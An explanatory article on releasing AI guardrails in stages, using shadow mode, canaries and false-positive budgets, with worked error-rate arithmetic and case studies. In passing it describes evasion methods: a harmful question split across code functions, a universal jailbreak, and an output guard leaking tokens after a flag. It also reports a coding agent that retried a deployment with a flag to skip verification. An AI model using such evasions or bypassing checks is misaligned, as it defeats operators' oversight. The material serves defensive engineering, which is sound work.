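# Canary rollout and false-positive budgets for new AI guardrails

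## What is a guardrail, and why release one in stages?

A guardrail (a guard, for short) is a classifier, a rule or a reviewing model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can trigger an intervention, such as a refusal, when something looks harmful. Every guard lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones. An operator who switches on a new guard for everyone exposes every user to whatever errors the tests missed. A staged release limits that exposure. The guard first runs on live traffic without intervening, then intervenes on a small share of it. The operator extends it to the rest only if wrongful interventions stay under the false-positive budget, a limit set beforehand.

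### Where a guard acts on a request

A pharmacology student might ask a hosted model how snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is harmless, and similar research has led to useful medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom in the work that led to captopril, a drug for hypertension. But the student's question also looks a little like one about toxins, so a guardrail could flag it by mistake.

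An input guard checks the prompt before the model answers. This stops a bad request early, but an attacker can disguise a prompt's purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question across functions in a piece of code and told the model to reassemble it. The paper's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt, then evaluates the growing response alongside it, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, and can stop the response partway through.

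In the version these Anthropic researchers built for production, a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The guard fires only if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold. The student's question could easily be in that 5.5% and still be answered, because a high probe score only triggers the second check.

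A guard can also check the finished answer. This gives it the most context, but if the service streams text to the screen, the user has already read the words. *LLM Guardrails in Production* (2025), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that most applications combine fast rules on each chunk of text as it appears with a slower model-based check once streaming ends.

If the student works through an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on its own, a guard can act just before a command runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a guard, a classifier, in its "auto mode". Most actions skip the classifier because a fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches. Anthropic's engineering account describes one blocked action, in which the agent retried a deployment command with a flag to skip verification after the command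 had failed a preliminary check. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the classifier sees the user's message and the bare command but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence the decision.

Many toolkits cover several of these points at once. *guardscope* (2026), which surveys runtime controls for agents, lists NeMo Guardrails, with checks on input, output and execution, and LlamaFirewall, which combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal and a scanner for insecure code. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.)

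### What an intervention costs a harmless user

The bluntest intervention is a refusal. A blocked response can leave an application with nothing to show, and most chatbots then display a canned apology, according to Google's guidance for developers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers using its API that when a classifier stops a response, they must remove or rephrase the offending turn or clear the conversation history, or further refusals will follow. The student might lose an hour of context because of one question about venom.

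A fallback is gentler because the request goes to a less capable model and the student still gets an answer, quite possibly a good one. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sends blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Specialists lose more. Anthropic said in August that this arrangement left Fable 5 not yet usable for professional biology research.

Blocked tool calls slow an agent down and reduce its autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent in auto mode usually responds to a block by finding another route or asking the user, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval. Someone who left the agent to work overnight may find it waiting for approval in the morning.

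Guardrail interventions are worse for users when they are hidden. A user who does not know that a guardrail has intervened cannot rephrase, switch tools or complain, and the operator loses a source of reports about false positives. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make visible a Fable 5 safeguard against frontier AI development, after first launching it hidden from users. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Guardrails also affect the requests they allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a small effect on latency, cost and token use.

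### Counting right and wrong flags

Measuring these errors requires four counts. A true positive is a harmful item that the guard flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a harmless item that the guard flags, and a true negative is one it lets pass.

*ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) gives results small enough to check by hand. The benchmark concerns tool routing, the step that decides which tool handles an agent's request. Of 48 cases, 14 were harmful "shadow routes" (no relation to shadow mode, below). The paper compared two defences, and its percentages imply these counts:

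| | Policy-constrained routing | Consensus replay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positives) | 14 | 8 |
| Harmful, missed (false negatives) | 0 | 6 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 7 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed (true negatives) | 27 | 34 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Policy-constrained routing flagged all 14 harmful items, while consensus replay flagged 8, or 57%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Policy-constrained routing flagged 21 items, of which 14 were harmful, so its precision was 67%. Consensus replay flagged only harmful items, so its precision was 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. It was 7 of 34, or about 21%, for policy-constrained routing and zero for consensus replay. The flag rate is the share of all items, harmful or harmless, that the guard flags. It was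 44% for policy-constrained routing and 17% for consensus replay.

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but when harm is rare, precision can be very low even if the false-positive rate is modest. In the benchmark, 29% of cases were harmful, and policy-constrained routing had a precision of 67%. If only one of 10,000 requests were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, it would catch the harmful request but also flag about 2,060 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to about 0.05%.

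Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and false positives, and operators sometimes accept that trade. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block on purpose, to be surer of blocking similar requests that are dangerous. Better training can improve both recall and the false-positive rate, up to a point. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, and for some policies no such algorithm exists. The proof doesn't show how often errors occur in practice, but it does mean that no one can promise zero errors for every policy, which is one reason to work with a budget.

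### The usual sequence of stages

A release begins with offline tests on stored examples. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes one such evaluation, in which a candidate could advance only if any drop in recall stayed within a preset range. Among the candidates that passed, the team picked the one that cut false positives most, provided that latency, cost and reliability were acceptable.

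A guard's refusal rate on stored examples only roughly predicts its rate on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two guards so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the same guards refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but another guard's could be above it.

In shadow mode, the guard runs on live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. Commercial services offer a similar mode. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documents an "annotate only" setting that returns the filter's labels and blocks nothing.

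The next stage is the canary, a small share of live traffic on which the guard may intervene for a limited time. The control is comparable traffic over the same period that has the existing guard or no guard. If the canary goes well, the operator promotes the guard to wider stages and finally to full traffic. If it goes badly, a rollback returns the traffic to the previous guard or setting. FeatBit's *LLM Guardrails With Feature Flags*, a vendor's guide, describes a similar path from an "offline gate" through an "observe mode" to an "internal canary" on the company's own employees.

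Most of this comes from site reliability engineering, Google's name for running large online services with the methods of software engineering. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, trace the canary metaphor to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who in 1913 proposed taking caged birds into mines to detect dangerous gases. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the software practice as putting a change into only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating how it performs there. The same chapter describes the forerunner of shadow mode, "teeing", which sends a new version a copy of live traffic and discards its responses.

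The error budget comes from the same discipline. Operators set an objective for a service, say that 99.9% of requests succeed, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget of allowed failures. Canaries use less of this budget because they expose only part of the traffic to a faulty release. In Google's example, a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles causes only 1% of the service's requests to fail if it runs on 5% of traffic.

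A false-positive budget applies the idea to guards. The operator sets the maximum rate (0.5%, for instance) or number of false positives that it will accept over a stated period and population. The term is an adaptation, not an established standard. Practitioners' guides offer rules of thumb. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, for example, advises keeping the cumulative false-positive rate of several chained guards below 2%. The analogy is imperfect because server errors usually appear in the logs, whereas somebody has to judge that a blocked request was harmless.

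### Why a guard is harder to canary than ordinary software

Google's automated canary system, which Davidovič and Beyer describe, checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. This works for most software because more errors are worse. But a guard is meant to block some requests, so if blocks triple in the canary, the new guard may be catching attacks that the old one missed or turning away students.

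A single release can block more harmful requests and more harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Both effects raise the block count, so they can't be told apart from the count alone. A drop in the count is also ambiguous. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, which was good news only because the company had also verified that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

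You can't tell from a denial rate alone whether the denials were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a denial by auto mode, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But a guard that blocked only harmless commands could produce the same rate.

Standard dashboards may not show the change. A classifier refusal on Anthropic's interface returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Refusals by the model itself arrive as ordinary text. Failed input checks return a 400-level error, but Google suggests leaving those codes out of canary evaluation because they often reflect users' mistakes. A dashboard that tracks only error rates and excludes 400-level codes could therefore show a healthy service even if a guardrail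 refused every request.

Counting refusals separately makes them visible, but it doesn't show whether an increase is good or bad. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) recommends automatic rollback if, among other triggers, the refusal rate jumps by more than 5%, though it acknowledges that extra refusals "may or may not be desirable". That trigger is sensible for a new model, but it could roll back a new guardrail for blocking what it was meant to block. Google's system has a related weakness because it fails a change that is unusual but desirable, then adapts when the engineers try again. Davidovič and Beyer caution that repeated retries can lead the system to treat a dangerous anomaly as normal.

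The rarity of harmful requests also makes recall hard to measure in a canary. If a service gets a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a canary on 1% of traffic gets 10,000 requests a day, of which on average one is harmful. The other 9,999 give a useful estimate of the false-positive rate, once somebody has checked the flagged ones. But one harmful request is far too few to estimate recall, and if the guard misses it, it looks like ordinary traffic and nobody may ever notice it.

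The published figures for auto mode also rest on far more evidence about false positives than about misses. According to besthub.dev, tests found a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. If these are treated as simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-positive rate and about 9% to 30% for the miss rate. Evidence about recall has to come largely from attacks that testers stage, because a live canary of ordinary size cannot supply large enough samples. Cunningham and colleagues relied on some 198,000 attempts by red-teamers (people hired to break the system), and Anthropic tested auto mode against 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study. Auto mode blocked 89% of them.

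## What can a guard show when it runs silently on live traffic?

A shadow run measures how often a new guard would intervene on live traffic and what the guard costs to run there. It can't measure how people respond to a block, because the guard doesn't block anyone.

### What happens to a request in shadow mode

Suppose the operator of the pharmacology student's chatbot wants to try a new guard. The student asks about snake venom, and the existing system answers as usual. The operator can send a copy of the exchange to the new guard, which scores it on separate machines, even minutes later, so it cannot delay the answer. Alternatively, the guard can score the response as the model writes it. A guard that uses the model's internal activations, like the linear probe in Anthropic's production system, almost has to work this way, because the text doesn't contain the activations and the operator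 would have to run the model again to recover them.

The guard scores the exchange, and if the score is above the threshold, the operator's log records a flag. The student still gets the same answer. With a streaming guard, the response continues past the point where an enforcing guard would have cut it off, so the log should also record where in the response the first flag occurred.

Each log entry should include the guard's version. Otherwise, if an engineer fixes a fault halfway through the run, the final count mixes verdicts from two different guards. Storing the score as well as the verdict lets the operator calculate later what flag rate another threshold would have given. If an older guard is already enforcing, the entry should also include its verdict. After promotion, users would notice extra interventions on requests that only the new guard flags, while requests that only the old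 guard flags would start getting through. Reviewers then decide which of the flagged requests were harmless.

Replaying stored traffic differs from running a guard silently on live traffic, though people often describe both in the same words. In a replay, the operator runs the guard over saved conversations. Replays are easy to repeat, and several candidate guards can score exactly the same items. But a saved sample is usually small, goes out of date, and can't show how the guard performs at the busiest hour of the day.

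### Anthropic's two measurements

Anthropic has published one measurement of each kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used stored traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained an input guard and an output guard on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, here about chemical weapons. They then drew 5,000 conversations at random from free and paid Claude.ai traffic and compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the guards.

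Refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the guards, which is about 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the paper says the increase was not statistically significant, so a sample of this size could not distinguish it from chance. The replay was more useful for ranking candidates. Three guards made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier all raised refusals by more than 0.38 points. Even a small replay can rule out a guard like an earlier prototype, which was tuned for robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

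Cunningham and colleagues carried out the later measurement, a true shadow run, in December 2025 on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which flagged 0.05% of all traffic. A million queries would therefore produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the larger classifier cleared roughly 99% of the queries it received.

The escalation rate largely determines how much compute the system uses. The larger classifier needs a lot of compute and the probe needs almost none, so the total depends on how often ordinary users trip the probe, which can only be measured on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues put the system's computing overhead at about an eighth of their earlier two-stage design's, which sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage and used a more compute-intensive classifier in its first.

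A month of live traffic provides far more evidence than 5,000 conversations, but that month may not be typical. This one included the Christmas holidays, when the pharmacology student and many working scientists may have been away.

### Why the two figures are hard to compare

The earlier 0.38% and the later 0.05% aren't directly comparable, because one is an increase in refusals and the other is a flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe the later figure as substantially lower, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it an 87% drop.

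Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 queries on its own, and a guard flags 50 queries, 30 of which the model would have refused anyway. The guard's flag rate is 0.5%, but it adds only 20 refusals, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. For the same guard on the same traffic, the increase in refusals will normally be smaller than the flag rate. This difference alone would make a comparison of the older system's increase in refusals with the newer system's flag rate understate how much the newer system improved.

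The units also differ, which probably distorts the comparison the other way. The 2025 figure is per conversation, and the later one is per query. If one query in a ten-query conversation is flagged, the whole conversation counts as flagged but only a tenth of its queries do, so the rate per conversation tends to be higher.

The production refusal rate of 0.073% mentioned earlier is a closer comparison, and it is about a fifth of 0.38%. It belongs to the previous generation of guards, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own tests.

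| Guard | What Anthropic measured | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as published in 2025 | Increase in refusals over an unguarded model | 5,000 stored Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Previous generation, rebuilt for the later paper | Refusal rate | First week after deployment | 0.073% |
| Production system | Flag rate | One month in shadow mode | 0.05% |

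Part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.073 arises because the two figures measure different quantities in different units, and part comes from the rebuilt guard. The new guard had a different output classifier, protected a newer model and covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The wider coverage is unlikely to explain the lower rate, since refusals came to about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic when Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to that broader field in 2025. The threshold is a more likely cause, because the 0.1% target on WildChat was stricter than the one the 2025 team had used.

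Going from 0.073% to 0.05% is a drop of about 32%, far less than 87%. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages over them were lower cost and better resistance to attack. Even this comparison is rough, because the paper gives two different sources for the final system's 0.05%. According to the appendix, the refusal rates come from each system's first week after deployment, but in the main text the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow run.

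Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The paper defines it over all queries. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − share of traffic that is harmful)

When hardly any traffic is harmful, the last term is close to 1, and the false-positive rate cannot be much above the flag rate. If every flag in the shadow run was a mistake, the false-positive rate was about 0.05%, and if half the flags were correct, it was about 0.025%. An operator can therefore tell without reviewing any flags that a guard that flags 0.05% of traffic is within a false-positive budget of 0.5%. If a guard flags 2%, the operator has to review flagged items to find out whether it is within the budget.

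That ceiling applies only to traffic as a whole. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry-related queries, which pharmacology students ask often. An operator of a busy service can calculate a separate flag rate for chemistry from a month's shadow log, whereas a sample of 5,000 conversations contains few from any one specialty.

### A fixed week of logging

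Silent running is routine in web security. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, maintains a web application firewall (WAF), a set of rules that block requests resembling known attacks. Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview* describes a seven-day release cycle. On release day, usually a Monday or Tuesday, new rules start in logging-only mode, recording the requests they match without blocking them. On the next release day, they switch to their intended action, which is often to block.

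When Cloudflare updates an existing rule, it first adds the new version as a separate rule marked "BETA", then updates the original a week later. During that week, the old version still protects the site and both versions process the same requests, so their matches can be compared directly.

Cloudflare asks its customers to check their own security events for false positives during the logging week, so the reviewers know which requests are normal for their site. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has no such reviewers, because its users never learn that a silent guard flagged them. But a company that supplies guards to other businesses could ask those businesses to do the same review.

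A rule that starts by only logging traffic may later be disabled instead of set to block. In Cloudflare's 2026 changelog, two new rules went from "Log" to "Block", one against an unrestricted file upload in Magento, an online-shop platform, and the other against a login bypass in a Fortinet product. A more general rule about manipulated web addresses went from "Log" to "Disabled". The changelog gives no reason, but Cloudflare keeps some rules disabled for testing, and customers can switch those on.

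A seven-day run includes every day of the week. On a large service, an hour may supply enough requests to measure the flag rate precisely, but they would all come from people awake and working at that hour. Cloudflare may also release rules against new vulnerabilities outside its usual cycle.

### A fault that appeared on the first day

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow run in unusual detail. Wu operates a system of AI agents that writes regular digests and analyses. The system sometimes turned an internal error into fluent, false text, such as when it reported captured error pages as a "platform crisis". Wu built an automated observer to catch such cases. It applies five fixed rules to each text and sends anything suspicious to a language model for a second check. In shadow mode, the observer's verdicts go into a separate part of a report. In enforcing mode, they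 lower the system's quality scores and alert a person.

In offline tests, the observer caught all six known bad texts and passed all four good ones. On its first run in production, a rule meant to catch repeated filler wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. In enforcing mode, this would have happened every day and buried any real warnings. Wu fixed the rule the same day by making it count only repeated descriptive text, then reran the offline tests and got the same results.

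The offline tests missed the fault because four good texts are too few to represent everything the system normally writes. Shadow mode is especially good at finding systematic errors like this one, since an error that recurs daily shows up on the first day. Rare errors are harder to rule out. After the fix, the observer ran for 26 days without flagging anything. If the days are independent, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm about one day in nine.

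This is one person's account of a system they built, ran and judged, and the observer checks for fabrication, not misuse. But the star-rating fault doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the outcome, and a guard against misuse could easily have a similar fault.

### When the log is empty

A shadow log with no flags can mean that the guard makes no mistakes, that the traffic contained nothing to flag, or that the guard isn't working. Wu's observer had caught none of four bad texts of kinds its rules did not cover, so 26 days without a flag were no evidence that nothing was wrong. Wu switched it to enforcing mode anyway, under criteria fixed before looking at the shadow data. It also raised no flags during twelve observed days in that mode. Wu reported its live precision as undefined rather than 100%, because there were no flags to divide by.

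In July 2026, the software-hosting company GitLab was replacing its rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. Engineers first ran the new limiter in shadow mode on a test copy of the service. According to GitLab's *Production Engineering*, a bug made it crash on nearly every request. The new limiter was designed to fail open, or let traffic through when it broke, so no request was blocked or slowed. The metric that should have shown where the old and new limiters disagreed stayed empty.

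Anyone who mistook the missing data for perfect agreement could have promoted a limiter that did nothing. The engineers noticed the problem because the measure was missing altogether and the system produced many error messages. Their planned fixes include an automatic warning for when the limiter records blocks but the comparison shows no data, and a requirement that disagreement stay under a set limit for 24 hours before the new limiter may enforce anything.

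Old log entries can also be misleading. For about two months, Wu's own software tests wrote about three fake failures a day into the production log. Wu discovered this when pulling data to decide whether to enforce the guard, and used a rule to exclude the fake entries.

The simplest check is to send a known bad example through the live path and see whether a flag appears in the log. Wu ran a stricter test offline. For each of the six known bad texts, the test switched off the rule that was supposed to catch it and confirmed that the text then got through, which proves that the rule had been catching it.

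### What people do after a block

In shadow mode, a student who asks about venom gets an answer whether or not the guard flags the question. The log therefore can't show whether a refusal would have led the student to rephrase and carry on, try four more times and be refused each time, or move to another service. It records a single flag whether the false positive would have delayed the user by ten seconds or driven them away.

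In shadow mode, a conversation also continues past the point where an enforcing guard might have stopped it. If the guard flags the third message, it may also flag the fourth and fifth because they refer back to the third. The flag rate per query could then overstate the number of interventions, though it could understate it if blocked users tend to retry. Counting the share of conversations with at least one flag removes some of this uncertainty, but only the canary can show what users do when they are blocked.

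Attackers also respond to blocks. Anthropic's announcement describes a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 participants who passed at least one level tried to get eight forbidden answers out of a model with enforcing guards. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every level. Participants got quicker feedback than a real attacker would, but they could see what failed and try something else, and a silent guard gives nobody a reason to do that. Attacks in a shadow log come from people who were not trying to evade that guard, so recall estimated from the log is probably too high.

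### A silent guard still uses the machine

On 2 July 2019 a Cloudflare engineer released a new firewall rule in "simulate" mode, in which it was supposed to log its matches and block nothing. Three minutes later the first alarm went off, and visitors to sites behind Cloudflare began to see error pages. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, Cloudflare (2019) reported the same day.

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the failure to a regular expression in the rule, a pattern for matching text that could make the matching software try an enormous number of combinations. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps when twenty x's follow the equals sign. On real requests, the rule used up the processors on every Cloudflare machine that handled web traffic. Engineers had to shut down the firewall worldwide, and traffic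 recovered 27 minutes after the release.

Simulate mode gave no protection because the rule still had to run to log anything. *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a 2019 analysis on the Surfing Complexity blog, lists among the contributing factors that simulated rules ran on the same machines as enforced ones. Cloudflare had tested the rule beforehand on requests it should block and requests it should let through, but these tests did not measure processor use.

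Cloudflare released its software in stages, starting with a location that only employees used, but firewall rules skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. A rule change usually reached every machine within seconds. After the outage, Cloudflare restored a limit on processor use that engineers had removed by mistake. It also planned to release rules in stages, except when responding to active attacks.

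Shadow mode for an AI guard therefore needs its own small first stage and a time limit on each check. Scoring a copy of the traffic on separate machines is safer still, but it doesn't measure how much delay the guard will add once answers have to wait for it. The guards that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Running them silently on all traffic would add that cost without protecting anyone, so an operator might prefer to shadow only a sample.

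### Errors at the switch

Switching a guard from silent to enforcing changes the live system in ways the shadow run has not tested. Before making the switch, Wu found that the program launching the observer never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so setting the mode to "on" would have left the observer in shadow mode. Wu fixed this, but an audit on the first day of enforcement found another fault. The observer's verdicts arrived after the system had prepared the quality scoring, so they had no effect on the scores, but the reports wrongly showed that they did.

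Sharma and colleagues found a more dangerous fault of this type during red-teaming. Their output guard correctly flagged harmful responses, but an error in the surrounding software could let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A shadow run would have recorded those verdicts as correct and missed the fault, because responses are supposed to continue in shadow mode. GitLab's engineers now plan to confirm that a blocked request returns the "too many requests" error before they turn on enforcement in their new rate limiter.

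The opposite mistake is to start enforcing by accident. GitLab did this in May 2020 when it switched on Cloudflare's firewall for its own service. GitLab's *Investigate/add alerting for sharp increase in WAF blocks* records that two sets of managed rules went live in their default mode instead of simulate mode. Some of the rules blocked traffic that looked like version control, the system programmers use to store and exchange code. Such traffic is GitLab's main business, though it may well be suspicious on most websites.

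GitLab's *CloudFlare WAF causing issues with git operations* (2020) reports that the firewall went on at 17:25. By 17:34 a user had reported that code operations were failing with a "forbidden" error, and an engineer turned the firewall off at about 17:39. A few minutes in simulate mode would have exposed the problem by logging the many ordinary code transfers the firewall would block, without stopping any of them. Instead, GitLab learned of the problem from a developer who couldn't copy a repository, and its engineers proposed alerts for sharp rises in blocks or falls in requests.

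## What does a false-positive budget of 0.5% mean, and how is the number chosen?

An operator who has a flag rate from a shadow run still needs a limit to compare it with. The 0.5% used here is an example, not an industry standard. Companies and researchers publish limits from 0.1% to 5%. How strict 0.5% is depends largely on what it is a percentage of.

### Half a percent of what?

Suppose the pharmacology student's chatbot receives a million requests a day from 50,000 people, each of whom has one session of 20 requests. One request in 10,000 is harmful, the guard catches 95% of those, and its false positives fall at random. The same 0.5% could then allow 5,000 wrongful interventions a day, or eight:

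| The limit is 0.5% of | What counts against it | Wrongful interventions allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Each harmless request the guard stops | About 5,000 |
| All requests | Each request the guard stops, rightly or wrongly | About 4,900 |
| Sessions | Each session with at least one wrongful stop | About 250 |
| Users, over 30 days | Each user with at least one wrongful stop | About 8 |

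The examples below use harmless requests as the denominator unless stated otherwise. The per-user limit is much stricter because each person makes 600 requests in 30 days, and a single false positive among them is enough to count that person against the budget.

A limit set as a share of all requests is a limit on the flag rate, so an operator can check it without reviewing any flags. But it also counts correct flags, so it can fail badly during an attack. If harmful requests rose to 1% of a million daily requests, a guard that caught 95% of them would make 9,500 correct flags a day and exceed a limit of 5,000 without one false positive. An operator who followed the limit would then roll back the guard when it was most useful.

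The budget also needs a time period. With steady traffic, a budget of 0.5% over 30 days would let a guard block 15% of harmless requests on one day and none on the other 29. Operators therefore also watch the burn rate, which is how fast the budget is being used up.

### How errors add up over a session

If the guard stops each harmless request with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the rest, a session of 20 harmless requests has a 90.5% chance (0.995^20) of running without interruption. The guard wrongly stops at least one request in the other 9.5% of sessions. For sessions of 100 harmless requests, that share rises to 39%.

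Figures for the same guard can differ widely depending on whether they count actions or sessions, especially for agents, which can take many actions in one session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, and Anthropic reported denials in about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto. At 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false positive. This isn't an estimate of Gusto's error rate, because some of its denials were presumably correct.

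In practice, errors are rarely independent. A student whose question about venom sets off the guard may well set it off again with a follow-up or a retry, so false positives cluster in fewer sessions. On the example service, 5,000 false positives could affect as few as 250 sessions, if the guard stopped every request in them, or as many as 5,000, if each session had only one. Independent errors would affect about 4,770 sessions, or 9.5%, which is close to the maximum. Clustering lowers that number but leaves people in the affected sessions worse off, because the guard stops them repeatedly.

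False positives also cluster by subject. Suppose 2% of harmless requests concern pharmacology, and the guard flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. This meets the budget, but a pharmacology student would have about one question in five flagged and would almost never finish a session of 20 questions without an interruption. A service with specialist users therefore needs a limit for each important group as well as an overall limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly separates the false-positive rate for short prompts that tend to trigger guards needlessly from the rate for random long-context traffic.

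### Why a guard within budget can be wrong 98% of the time

On the example service, 100 of the million daily requests are harmful. The guard catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, about 5,000. Of some 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, so the precision is 1.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful,

precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

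Better recall would hardly help, since even a guard that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of only 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of the budget. If 1% of requests were harmful, however, the original guard would have a precision of 66%.

So a guardrail can be within its budget even if 49 of every 50 flags in the log are mistakes. Whether stopping one attack justifies interrupting 53 users depends on how much harm the attack and the interruptions would each cause.

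### Deriving the budget from costs

Let *H* be the harm that a true positive prevents and *C* the cost of a false positive, in the same unit. The guard does more good than harm as long as its true positives times *H* exceed its false positives times *C*. Rearranged, this gives a break-even rate:

highest acceptable false-positive rate = recall × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *H* ÷ *C*

If a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 0.5% false-positive rate means it flags about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. It breaks even if preventing one harm is worth that many false positives.

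Breaking even is a weak test, because a guard can pass it overall even if the last flags added by loosening its threshold do more harm than good. A better method is to loosen the threshold in steps and check how much additional harm each step prevents. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides figures for this, using 344 harmful requests that a Gemma model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. These requests are a good test of prevented harm, because flagging a request the model would have refused anyway prevents nothing. Karne set each of seven monitors to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on harmless chatbot prompts and counted how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed.

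WildGuard, a classifier that reads the prompt, let through 298 at 0.1%, 221 at 0.5%, 177 at 1% and 39 at 10%. If the 100 harmful requests a day on the example service were as hard to catch as Karne's, each step would cost this much:

| Budget raised | Extra harmful requests caught per day | Extra false positives per day | False positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1% | 13 | 1,000 | 75 |
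| From 0.1% to 0.5% | 22 | 4,000 | 180 |
| From 0.5% to 1% | 13 | 5,000 | 390 |
| From 1% to 2% | 13 | 10,000 | 780 |
| From 2% to 5% | 15 | 30,000 | 1,950 |
| From 5% to 10% | 12 | 50,000 | 4,200 |

An operator willing to accept 300 false positives to prevent one harm would raise the budget from 0.1% to 0.5% and stop there, because the next step adds 390 false positives per additional catch. An operator willing to accept 1,000 would go to 2%. Going to 5% would add 15 more catches, with three times as many false positives per catch as the guard's overall average of about 650 at that budget. The totals alone would hide this difference and suggest 5%. If harmful requests were ten times as common, every figure in the last column would fall to a tenth, and the operator willing to accept 300 could justify 5%.

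Recall doesn't always rise this smoothly with the false-positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested a detector called MTK, which reads a model's internal activations, against twelve families of jailbreaks. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks in one family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. An operator who chose a 5% budget because it is a round number would have missed most of those attacks. It's worth plotting recall against the false-positive rate before fixing the budget.

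The cost *C* depends on the intervention. If a fallback is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal and prevents as much harm, a prevented harm that was worth 300 refusals is worth 1,500 fallbacks, and the table would support a budget of 2% instead of 0.5%. That budget is probably too high, because the weaker model may still give an attacker some help. In auto mode, a false positive usually makes the agent retry once. Anthropic says this design makes the 0.4% rate tolerable, and that it would be a serious usability problem if every false positive ended the session.

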